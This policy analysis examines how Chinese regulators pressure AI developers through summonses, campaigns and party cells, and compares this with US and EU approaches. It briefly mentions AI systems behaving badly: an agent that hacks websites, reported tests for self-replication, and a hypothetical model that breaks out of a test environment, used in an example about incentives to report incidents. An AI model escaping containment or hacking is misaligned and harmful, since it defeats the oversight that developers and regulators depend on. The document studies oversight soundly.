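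| | ByteDance summons, April | Campaign results, July | Commerce ministry meetings, June and July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | ByteDance's three products | Five companies, all as good examples | None; anonymous sources named three companies |
| Facts found | Faulty labelling, with no count | Types of violation and national totals | None |
| Legal basis | Three sets of rules | No law named | None |
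| Demands | Correct the labelling | General tasks for local offices and platforms | None; sources described possible limits on foreign access |
| Deadline | None reported | None | None |
| Result | A warning and action against staff | Numbers of items, accounts and products | None |

China's disclosure rules partly explain why the ByteDance case is the most specific. The Regulations on Open Government Information require agencies to publish penalty decisions they think have some social impact, and let them withhold enforcement files and records of internal discussions. ByteDance's warning was a penalty, but informal pressure is least visible when it works as intended, because a summons that ends with a promise to improve may leave only a transcript in a file.

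Campaign notices can also mislead readers about who did something wrong. In its July notice, the CAC named Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek as platforms that had tightened their controls. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation, lists the same five under "enforcement results" of an "investigation" involving them. The CAC had not accused any of them of a violation, but it also hadn't explained what was wrong with their earlier controls.

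In September the CAC did publish examples of offenders. According to Xinhua, they included accounts that used face- and voice-swapping tools to impersonate public figures, and sites hosting AI agents with sexually explicit pictures or dialogue. The large platforms again appeared as companies that had improved.

The public can send information to regulators more easily than it can get information from them. For the 2026 campaign, the CAC opened a special channel for complaints about AI misuse, and Jiangsu province opened another for five kinds of violation, including data poisoning. Shanghai's office encouraged platforms to publish their own notices about what they had done. These could provide some of the missing information, though a platform has little reason to disclose its worst failures.

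### What the campaign tallies measure

The five tallies below count action against AI-related content or products. The set is incomplete, but it includes a city figure and a national figure for the same campaign, and two national figures from 2026 that seem to conflict. The sources are TechNode (2025) for Shanghai, MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) for the 2025 national total, TechNode (2026) for February 2026, and the CAC notice and Xinhua report for the last two rows.

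| Tally | Items removed | Accounts penalised | Products dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, June 2025 | More than 820,000 | More than 1,400 | About 2,700 AI agents |
| National, June 2025 | More than 960,000 | Nearly 3,700 | More than 3,500 AI products |
| National, February 2026 | More than 543,000 | 13,421 | None reported |
| National, July 2026 | More than 6 million | More than 26,000 | More than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products |
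| National, September 2026 | More than 5.61 million | More than 49,000 | More than 2,400 websites and apps |

The July and September figures probably cover separate phases. September's counts of items and products are both lower than July's, which would be impossible if they were running totals. The targets Xinhua listed in September also match those the CAC announced in July for phase two.

The pace of removals also fits this reading. The campaign began on 30 April, according to Digital Policy Alert, so 6 million items by 6 July is about 90,000 a day. If phase two began when the CAC announced the July results, its 5.61 million items are about 97,000 a day. Together, the two phases would have removed more than 11.6 million items. The CAC did not give a start and end date with each figure, which would have settled the matter.

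The 2025 national total has a different problem. It seems to depend heavily on how Shanghai counted. Shanghai's total was about 85% of the national one, even though Shanghai reported 11 days earlier. If the national figure included Shanghai's, the rest of China, including the home cities of ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, removed only about 140,000 items. Shanghai's office was supervising Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and PDD, which have users all over the country, so it may have counted their removals nationwide. Other offices may have counted differently or been slow to report.

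Even a perfect count of removals would not measure harm, because one item could be a video millions had watched or a copy nobody had opened. The national total for the first phase of the campaign was more than six times higher in 2026 than in 2025. This could mean that people misused AI more, platforms found more of the misuse, or officials defined it more broadly.

A better test would compare random samples of 10,000 new posts taken before and after a campaign. If the number of unlabelled AI posts fell from 300 to 100, the campaign probably worked, even if platforms then removed fewer items because there were fewer to find.

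### Can a company challenge a summons?

A company that objects to a regulator's action has two formal options in China. It can apply for administrative review, normally within 60 days of learning of the action, and a government body will re-examine it. Or it can sue under the Administrative Litigation Law, normally within six months.

Whether a firm can challenge a summons depends on what kind of act a summons is. Chinese scholars disagree about whether it is administrative guidance, an order, a step in an investigation or a separate category. The Supreme People's Court's 2018 interpretation of the Administrative Litigation Law bars courts from reviewing non-binding guidance, preparatory steps and acts that have no real effect on anyone's rights or duties, so a judge who saw a summons as merely a talk would refuse the case.

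The company could reply that the talk was not voluntary, because Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law requires a summoned company to take measures and correct the problem, which sounds much more like an order than advice. The table shows how a court would probably treat different actions under these rules.

| What officials did | Could the company sue? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Gave general advice at a forum | Probably not | It is guidance |
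| Criticised the company at a summons | Probably not | It has no clear effect on the company's rights |
| Told the company at a summons to delay a particular model | Arguably | The demand may work as an order |
| Issued a formal rectification order | Generally yes | It creates a duty |
| Issued a warning or fine | Yes | It is an administrative penalty |

ByteDance could therefore have contested its warning in April, and probably the rectification order, but it would have had more trouble contesting the meeting.

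The Supreme People's Court has left some room for challenges to procedural steps. In Guiding Case 69, a father sued a city labour bureau that had suspended its decision on whether his son's death was a work injury. The court allowed the case because the suspension clearly affected his rights and he had no later decision to challenge. A developer could make a similar argument if a CAC office summoned it and then left its next filing undecided for months.

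But a lawsuit would rarely be worth it for a developer. Suing does not normally suspend the regulator's decision, and the court has six months to give a first judgment, by which time the developer may have a newer model. A public hearing could also reveal the problem the developer wanted to keep quiet.

The developer would also be taking on a politically powerful opponent. Zhuang Rongwen leads the CAC, directs the general office of the Communist Party's cyberspace commission and is a deputy head of the party's propaganda department, according to *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* from Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. A company that disagrees with the regulator can do what Ctrip did and deny the problem while changing little, which is easier than suing, at least until the national regulator loses patience.

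The lack of lawsuits helps officials act quickly, which would be valuable if a dangerous model were about to be released. But it also means courts rarely explain what officials may demand at a summons. A developer told to run a badly designed biological test would have no published ruling to rely on, and the next developer might be given the same test.

### DeepSeek's unpublished tests

Chow's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* relies on a single anonymous source, described as familiar with the matter, for its report that DeepSeek privately tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills. DeepSeek did not respond to Chow's request for comment. It is unclear when it ran the tests or on which models.

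If the source is right, DeepSeek did some of what a frontier regulator would want, even though no law required it. But other developers can't learn from the work. Moonshot, for example, also releases open weights and would want to know whether a DeepSeek model had copied itself, which tools it had used and how many attempts it had needed. Without that information, Moonshot might have to discover the same danger itself, possibly after a release.

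Reassuring results are also useful, as long as others can see how the developer got them. Outside researchers could then spot a weak test, and people building products on DeepSeek's weights could decide what extra safeguards to add.

Officials could pass such lessons between companies without publishing them, and a guided forum would be a good place to do it. A regulator could describe a dangerous behaviour without naming the developer and ask the other companies to check for it. This would help Chinese developers but not foreign ones, and foreign governments would still have to rely on China's account of what its developers had done.

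### What Washington can confirm

That last problem now matters for diplomacy. China and the United States held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations in September 2026. China's commerce ministry announced that it had taken place but did not say what the two sides discussed, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold another round of talks in November and to create a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical apart from that name, and neither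 defines an AI incident.

On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the two governments had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

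Chinese commentators have noticed the same gap. Yuyuan Tantian, the state-media account, argued before the November talks that the two countries should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It said they should then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report. It added that without reports nobody can build a record of cases and learn how the risks develop.

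Xi and Trump did not publicly answer any of these questions when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, while Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that China's foreign ministry gave no details or timeline for the plan.

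Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate November round of AI talks. On 24 November Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system.

If Chinese regulators make their demands of developers privately, any international agreement on frontier AI safety would be hard to verify. Suppose the Chinese government told American officials that a developer had delayed a model because it did too well on a cyberattack test. The officials would have no published order or test result to check the claim against. If the developer later released the model's weights, they could test those, but they still couldn't tell whether the developer had tested an earlier version or was using a more dangerous one internally.

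Asia Society's Center for China Analysis describes a further obstacle, an "expertise-authority gap". In both China and the United States, the people who know how to test models are often separate from the agencies with the power to act on the results. The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can't block a release. Its nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, does no testing itself, although some of its members do.

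The two sides also distrust requests for access. Chinese researchers say that serious safety testing requires access to the model, but in Washington this can sound like an attempt to obtain American technology. Publishing test results would partly solve this problem, because each government could learn something about the other's models without handing over its own.

### Published duties in California and Europe

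California's SB 53 takes a more public approach. Since January 2026 it has required every large frontier developer to publish a frontier safety policy and follow it, as Zhang and colleagues explain. A foreign official or a rival engineer can read the policy and look for signs that the company isn't following it.

The EU code of practice is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act, while those that don't must show compliance another way. Developers that sign must have a similar policy before they put a model on the market. Much of the detail goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

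California also allows some secrecy. Developers can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, and the incident reports they send to the state are exempt from public-records requests. In both places, outsiders know what the developer has to do even when they can't see everything it found, which is the main difference from a Chinese summons. China could get much of this benefit by publishing the standard demands it makes of every frontier developer.

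### The case for confidential supervision

There are good reasons to keep some of this work secret. A full account of how a model helped someone plan a cyberattack could help the next attacker, and a published list of test questions would let developers train their models to pass. Bank supervisors likewise keep much of their work confidential because news of a weakness can cause a panic. A developer may also be more candid with officials if it expects its worst results to stay private.

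The United States keeps important AI tests secret too. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment, according to Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities and encouraged developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. That month officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its model evaluations. Chinese officials could fairly object if American officials demanded more openness than the United States practises.

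But the American nuclear tests have advantages over a private talk between the CAC and a developer. Government specialists in nuclear weapons take part, so the developer doesn't evaluate its model alone. Anthropic and the government also developed classifiers that detect dangerous nuclear questions, and are sharing the method with other developers through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. The public knows that the testing exists, though the most sensitive details stay secret.

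China has not publicly given any institution a comparable role. The Center for China Analysis finds that Chinese technical bodies appear to lack the links with biosecurity, cybersecurity and police experts needed to test models under classified conditions. Until they have those links, the information kept confidential would mostly be the developer's own account of its tests.

Regulators could publish a short record of each test while keeping the dangerous details secret. The record would include the model, the tester, the type of risk tested, whether the safeguards were on, and the regulator's decision. None of that would help anyone build a weapon, but other developers and governments would know that the test had taken place.

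## Arbitrary and politically driven enforcement

Politics could distort informal pressure for frontier safety. Officials might treat the same risk differently depending on who built the model, or lose interest in safety when economic or foreign policy goals take priority. They might also cite safety to justify measures they want for other reasons, such as tighter censorship. Published criteria would help expose favouritism but would be little use if leaders abandoned the policy altogether.

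It is especially hard to spot when officials in China are using safety as a cover, because one word, anquan (安全), means both safety and security. An official who invokes it could be worried about a model that helps make pathogens, a stolen trade secret or a chatbot that criticises the party. Officials can even use the word to justify looser rules. The Carnegie Endowment quotes a saying common in party circles: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

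### Why China cracked down on its technology companies

The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 is the best-studied case of Chinese regulators suddenly changing course, and experts still disagree about the motive. In May 2022, as leaders began to signal a softer line, the online magazine ChinaFile asked four experts whether the crackdown was ending. Rui Ma thought officials were mostly bringing a very loose system up to the standard of developed economies, with rules they had been preparing for years. Ruihan Huang thought they were responding to monopolistic behaviour that had angered the public. Xibai Xu emphasised the party's wish to control where and how the private sector grows. Graham Webster distinguished long-planned data laws from apparently punitive action against companies that had seemed to defy the authorities, such as Ant and Didi.

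The table sets out these explanations along with competition between agencies, which is part of Angela Zhang's model. The last column is inference.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What it doesn't explain | What it could mean for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party control | Officials stopped Ant's listing soon after Jack Ma criticised financial regulators, and investigated Didi after it listed against their reported advice | Years of work on ordinary data and competition law | A defiant developer gets into trouble sooner than a careless one |
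| Real market and data problems | Alibaba did punish merchants for using rivals, and merchants had complained for years | Why so many agencies acted at once after tolerating this for so long | Officials might act on a real hazard if they heard about it |
| Competition between agencies | The CAC expanded from content into data and algorithms; SAMR's antitrust bureau gained rank and staff | Whether the agencies sought these powers or leaders simply gave them more work | Several agencies chase popular issues and none takes on biological risk |
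| Industrial policy | Gaming, online finance and private tutoring suffered, while chips, robotics and AI remained priorities | Action against exclusive deals and other specific abuses | Developers get support and protection more readily than scrutiny |

The timing of the Ant case favours the party-control explanation. Aifang Ma (2024) argues in *"Informal Regulation" of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building* that the financial liberalisation Jack Ma wanted conflicted with the party's position at a tense moment in the trade war. But regulators also had a financial reason to worry about Ant's lending, and she notes that Jack Ma's speech brought no immediate sanctions.

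Huang attributes the timing to more ordinary causes. The government created SAMR only in 2018, by merging three smaller agencies, and 2021 was a relatively calm year between the first wave of Covid-19 and the 2022 party congress. The new regulator might well have acted then even without a political grudge.

The evidence for agency rivalry is the weakest, because an agency that gains power from a crackdown may not have started it. Webster's mixed account fits best. Officials dealt with real abuses, but a company's politics seems to have affected when they acted and how severely they punished it. For AI safety, this means a regulator could be justified in summoning a developer and still have chosen it over an equally careless rival for political reasons.

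Xu argued that online businesses suffered in the crackdown partly because they drew money and engineers away from industries that Beijing valued more, including AI. If he is right, officials would be less tough on a frontier AI developer than the crackdown suggests.

### What the crackdown cost

The best-known estimate is based on the fall in share prices. By July 2023, the Hong Kong-listed shares of Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese technology companies had lost roughly $1.1 trillion in value since the suspension of Ant's listing, according to ThePrint. Because this figure compares market values at two dates, it also includes losses from the pandemic, the weak economy and American threats to remove Chinese companies from US stock exchanges. Xu noted that one such threat triggered a massive sell-off in March 2022.

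Event studies measure the effect of regulation more directly, by tracking how share prices move around an announcement. *Impact of Antitrust Regulations on Firm Market Value* (2025) found that stock markets reacted more strongly to Chinese antitrust legislation than to European or American legislation. It attributes the difference to investors expecting the Chinese authority to use more discretion in enforcement. That is plausible, but the Chinese rules may also have surprised investors more.

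Competition rules are supposed to help new companies by restraining large ones. *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition* (Rong, Sokol et al., 2023) tested whether China's antitrust guidelines for platforms did this, using difference-in-differences to compare changes in the number of investments and start-up entry in affected markets with changes elsewhere. For example, if investments fell from 100 to 70 in the affected markets and from 100 to 90 elsewhere, the method would attribute the extra fall of 20 to the guidelines.

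The published version of the study, *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship*, reports that entrepreneurship in the affected markets weakened after the guidelines. This is better evidence than a fall in share prices, because a general slump should also affect the comparison markets. But officials were also tightening data rules and punishing individual platforms at the time. If those measures hit the affected markets harder, the estimated effect of the guidelines could include some of the effects of those measures.

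None of these estimates measures what it would cost if officials demanded safety tests. A biological test is cheap and, if predictable, should not frighten investors much. But investors might see the first summons over a dangerous model as the start of another crackdown, and that possibility would give officials a reason not to issue it.

### How the crackdown ended

Officials began reassuring companies well before they finished punishing them. In March 2022 Vice Premier Liu He backed overseas listings, and officials called for regulation to be "standardized, transparent, and predictable". In April the Politburo promised to support the internet economy. Shanghai's stock index rose 4.6% in the week after Liu's remarks, according to Xu, then fell to its lowest level since June 2020 because investors saw no lasting change.

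In July 2023, people took Ant's fine as the end of the crackdown, according to Lilian Zhang, a reporter at the South China Morning Post. Within days, the state planner praised Alibaba and Tencent for their contribution to innovation, a little over two years after officials had punished Alibaba.

Huang and Rui Ma believed in 2022 that regulators had eased off partly because companies had corrected many of the problems. But Ctrip was still forcing hotels into exclusive deals in 2025, so at least some of the abuses outlasted the crackdown. A safety campaign could likewise end because the economy needed help, before developers had fixed the faults that prompted it.

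### Would pressure for safety survive a slump or a race?

The Carnegie Endowment sees a regular pattern in Chinese AI policy since 2017. Leaders use AI to drive growth and leave companies alone when they think China is technologically weak, then reassert control when they feel strong.

| Era | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, little regulation |
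| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | Confident, especially in facial recognition | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Tight control of companies and content |
| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after the release of ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules; more influence for the NDRC |
| Crossroads, from early 2025 | Confident again after DeepSeek's success | Weak | Signs of tighter control, with the direction uncertain |

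Carnegie argues that technological confidence and economic growth moved together until 2025, which made policy fairly easy to predict. The first era doesn't quite fit because regulation was light while the economy was growing well, which suggests that technological confidence may matter more than growth. Four eras are too few to settle the question, especially since analysts drew the lines between them afterwards.

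Frontier safety also has a different history from content control. The party's leadership called for AI safety oversight in July 2024, when the economy was weak and Chinese developers were still catching up. But Carnegie found no clear sign of a government-connected safety institution in the months that followed, and TC260 left dangerous capabilities out of the draft filing standard during the same period. Leaders still raised safety concerns during the slump, but officials were less willing to impose new duties.

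The NDRC's growing influence could make new duties harder to impose. During the Catch-Up Era, it promoted a requirement to assess how new regulations would affect the economy, particularly business confidence. A binding frontier AI rule would probably have to pass this assessment. A private summons might avoid it, which is one practical advantage of informal pressure during a slump.

A race with the United States could weaken safety in two ways. If Chinese developers fell far behind, officials would probably be reluctant to delay their best models. In late 2022, American chip controls and the release of ChatGPT prompted leaders to give up some control to help companies catch up. If developers did catch up, officials might tighten control but aim it at keeping the technology in China. After DeepSeek's breakthrough, authorities in Zhejiang reportedly began to screen its potential investors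 and told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly handed over their passports because they had access to possible state secrets.

Chinese leaders have a selfish reason to care about dangerous models, even in an AI race. An open-weight model that can be used to attack American hospitals can also be used to attack Chinese ones, and criminals in China can download it as easily as anyone else. That argument is more likely to remain persuasive during a trade war than an appeal to global cooperation.

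### The blocked sale of Manus

The Manus case shows how far officials will go to keep AI technology in Chinese hands. The AI-agent company's Chinese founders moved it to Singapore in June 2025 and agreed that December to sell it to Meta for more than $2 billion. CMS notes that the company had also dismissed most of its employees in China and blocked access to its product there. Critics call this kind of move "Singapore washing".

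On 27 April 2026 the NDRC prohibited the sale of Manus to Meta and told everyone involved to withdraw. Its one-line statement did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) noted that the NDRC did not elaborate on its reasons and that the order came weeks before a high-profile summit.

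The block was a formal decision, not a summons, made under rules on security reviews of foreign investment that took effect in 2021. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Kenneth Zhou (2026), a lawyer at the Chinese firm JunHe, describes three stages of review lasting 15, 30 and 60 business days, the last of which can be extended. He thinks officials were worried about losing technology, data and skilled people to an American rival, and about a company moving its headquarters to escape Chinese rules. He does not suggest that they found Manus's agent dangerous.

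Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* calls the review mechanism a weapon that Beijing had never publicly used. It also questions whether the rules applied, because they cover investments within China and Meta had bought a company based in Singapore. Officials could argue that the original business was still partly in China, or that the technology should never have left. Officials did not say in the notice which argument they relied on, so other founders cannot tell how far the precedent extends.

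The order still worked. In August, Manus said it would become independent again, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026). China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) calls this a rare unwinding of a high-profile, cross-border technology deal.

The Manus case shows why it matters that regulators explain their decisions, although an ownership dispute is weak evidence of how officials would handle a dangerous model. If the NDRC had blocked the release of a model with a one-line reference to security, other developers could not have told whether the model had failed a cyber test or was simply too valuable to share. They would have learned to stay on good terms with the NDRC without learning what to fix in their models.

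### Party cells inside companies

The Communist Party also influences companies from within through party cells, the organisations its members form in their workplaces. Party rules generally call for a cell wherever at least three members work. Aifang Ma treats the promotion of these cells as a form of informal regulation because it lets party bodies influence a company without going through a state regulator.

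Ma checked company websites and news reports for the 100 leading Chinese internet companies of 2020. She found Party cells in 76 of the 89 private ones, including every private company in the top 30. The other 13 may have had cells that they did not publicise. Of those 76, 57 had formed their first cell in 2013 or later, after Xi Jinping came to power. Companies that publish content were especially likely to have a cell, even if they were small.

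A party cell cannot make a company's business decisions, but it can recommend party members for important jobs, recruit employees to the party and pass staff concerns to local officials. The social media platform Sina Weibo put party members in content-moderation roles. The head of the local cyberspace administration leads the local party committee that oversees these cells, so the same official can supervise a company through both the regulator and the party.

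This can lead to unequal treatment. Ma reports that companies with cells have simpler procedures for bank loans and better access to policymakers. The founder of the cybersecurity company 360, which formed a cell in 2011, joined a national political advisory body and proposed digital security services for cities, a market in which 360 is strong. The chief executive of Doctor Peng, a data company with no known cell, has never been chosen for such a body. A comparison of two companies is weak evidence, and Ma acknowledges that the difference may have other causes.

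Nor does loyalty guarantee protection. Alibaba formed a party branch in 2000 and still received its record antitrust fine in 2021.

Party cells could in theory help with frontier safety. An engineer worried about a dangerous test result might tell the cell, which could tell local officials before the company did. But senior managers also led the party cell at 76.7% of the 722 important internet companies that the authorities listed in 2021, so an engineer could report a hidden incident to the manager who had hidden it. There is no public evidence that cells have passed on reports of this kind.

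Companies have no legal way to hold the party bodies accountable, and Ma found that nobody had ever legally challenged those in charge of party-building. If a party cell pressed a developer to drop an embarrassing safety test, outsiders would be even less likely to hear about it than about a summons.

### How fear could affect safety work

Before it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, Zhipu (Z.ai) told investors it could not be sure that regulators would always find it compliant, and that this "may expose us to significant legal, financial and operational consequences", according to *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Star. Companies routinely list everything that might go wrong when they sell shares, and Zhipu also warned about the paperwork for its office leases. The warning is evidence that the company saw a legal risk worth disclosing,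 but not that it had changed its safety work.

Unpredictable punishment could still give a developer a reason to hide incidents. Suppose it discovers that a model broke out of a test environment, and it thinks there is a 10% chance that officials will find out on their own. If being found out would cost it 500 million yuan, hiding the incident has an expected cost of 50 million. A rule that capped the cost of prompt reporting at 5 million yuan would make reporting cheaper. But if the company thought officials were equally likely to do nothing or to delay its next model at a cost of 200 million yuan, reporting would have an expected cost of 100 million, and hiding the incident would be cheaper.

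This is an inference about incentives. There is no public case of a Chinese AI developer hiding a dangerous incident because it feared regulators. The closest evidence is the accident statistics that officials adjusted to protect their careers and the suppressed warnings in Wuhan.

A visit to Chinese laboratories in May 2026 provides a little evidence of candour. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports that one developer told foreign visitors its main difficulty was stopping an agent from hacking websites. But the hosts were trying to make a good impression, and discussing a general problem with visitors is easier than reporting a specific incident to the CAC.

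There is stronger evidence that political content gets more attention than dangerous capabilities. Carnegie reports that specialised CAC teams focused heavily on politically sensitive questions when they audited models. DeepSeek's models have given visibly more restricted answers on political topics since the leadership endorsed the company, according to Lingua Sinica, while those from Z.ai and Moonshot answer more openly on subjects such as human rights. These differences may reflect each company's culture and customers rather than unequal pressure from the CAC.

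Whether this work displaces hazard testing is less clear. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills despite its political caution. Technicians at Moonshot, whose models are less restricted on political topics, told the visitors that safety research was "overrated" and that their limited computing power left little reason to study superintelligence. Their reasons for neglecting some risks had nothing to do with censorship. Still, a company with a small safety team will probably start with the issues that could lead to the loss of its licence to operate.

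Manus, the best evidence that companies might move abroad, wanted foreign capital and customers, and fear of a safety regulator does not appear to have played a part. Kenneth Zhou mentions export controls, data rules and investment restrictions among the usual reasons for such moves. Trivium China warns that uncertainty about what counts as a forbidden technology transfer could make founders leave earlier or avoid starting companies in China. But officials are making it harder to leave. The law firm Withers (2026) reports that the securities regulator is also pushing companies to list in Hong Kong directly instead of through offshore holding companies.

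A developer that left China would not necessarily become less safe, since another country might regulate it better, but Chinese officials would have a harder time summoning it.

The visitors also found that unpredictability can make companies hurry. One person told them privately that the CAC was taking a fairly hands-off approach for now. Companies seemed to assume they should do as much as possible before getting a "tap on the shoulder". If that is accurate, companies may be releasing models sooner because they expect future control, which leaves less time for testing. This rests on one observer's impressions, though, and commercial competition would also push companies to release sooner.

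### Using discretion for safety, and limiting it

Officials can also use their discretion to make people safer. Chinese carmakers expected approval for certain self-driving systems in 2025 and had started preparing to mass-produce the vehicles. In March three university students died in a crash while using Xiaomi's assisted-driving mode, and regulators slowed the approvals, according to The Star. Carmaking is an important industry, so this is evidence that officials will delay a valuable technology over safety, although they did so only after people had died.

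Formal law does not guarantee fairness either. Webster pointed out in 2022 that the Cybersecurity Law had for years required reviews before certain data could leave China, yet none of the American companies in a recent survey had undergone one. Officials can suddenly enforce a rarely enforced rule against a company they dislike. The Manus decision had a legal basis and a written procedure, but it was still harder to understand than many summonses. The problem is not unique to China. Kenneth Zhou compares the Chinese review to the US committee that screens foreign investment, which also has broad discretion and weighs politics and strategy.

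Preventing arbitrary enforcement therefore depends more on whether officials commit in advance to what will trigger action than on whether they use binding law or informal pressure. China's work-safety officials already make this commitment when they tie summonses to the number and severity of accidents. For AI, regulators could publish three triggers: a missed test, a score above a set limit, or an incident of a defined severity. The same triggers would apply to every frontier developer, including DeepSeek and any company with state investors.

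Officials would then have to cite the trigger whenever they summoned a developer or delayed a model. If they acted on a start-up's score and then ignored a higher one at a national champion, anyone with both records could see the inconsistency. They would also find it harder to present an export restriction or a censorship demand as a safety measure, because no test result would support the claim. Content complaints could go through a separate process, so that a developer could report a dangerous capability without prompting an inspection of its chatbot's political statements.

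A broad exception for national security could make published triggers meaningless, and a developer could still adjust its score to stay below the threshold. China's leaders could also still drop the policy in an economic slump. But officials would then have to withdraw the triggers or visibly stop applying them, whereas they can end a private campaign of summonses without telling anyone.
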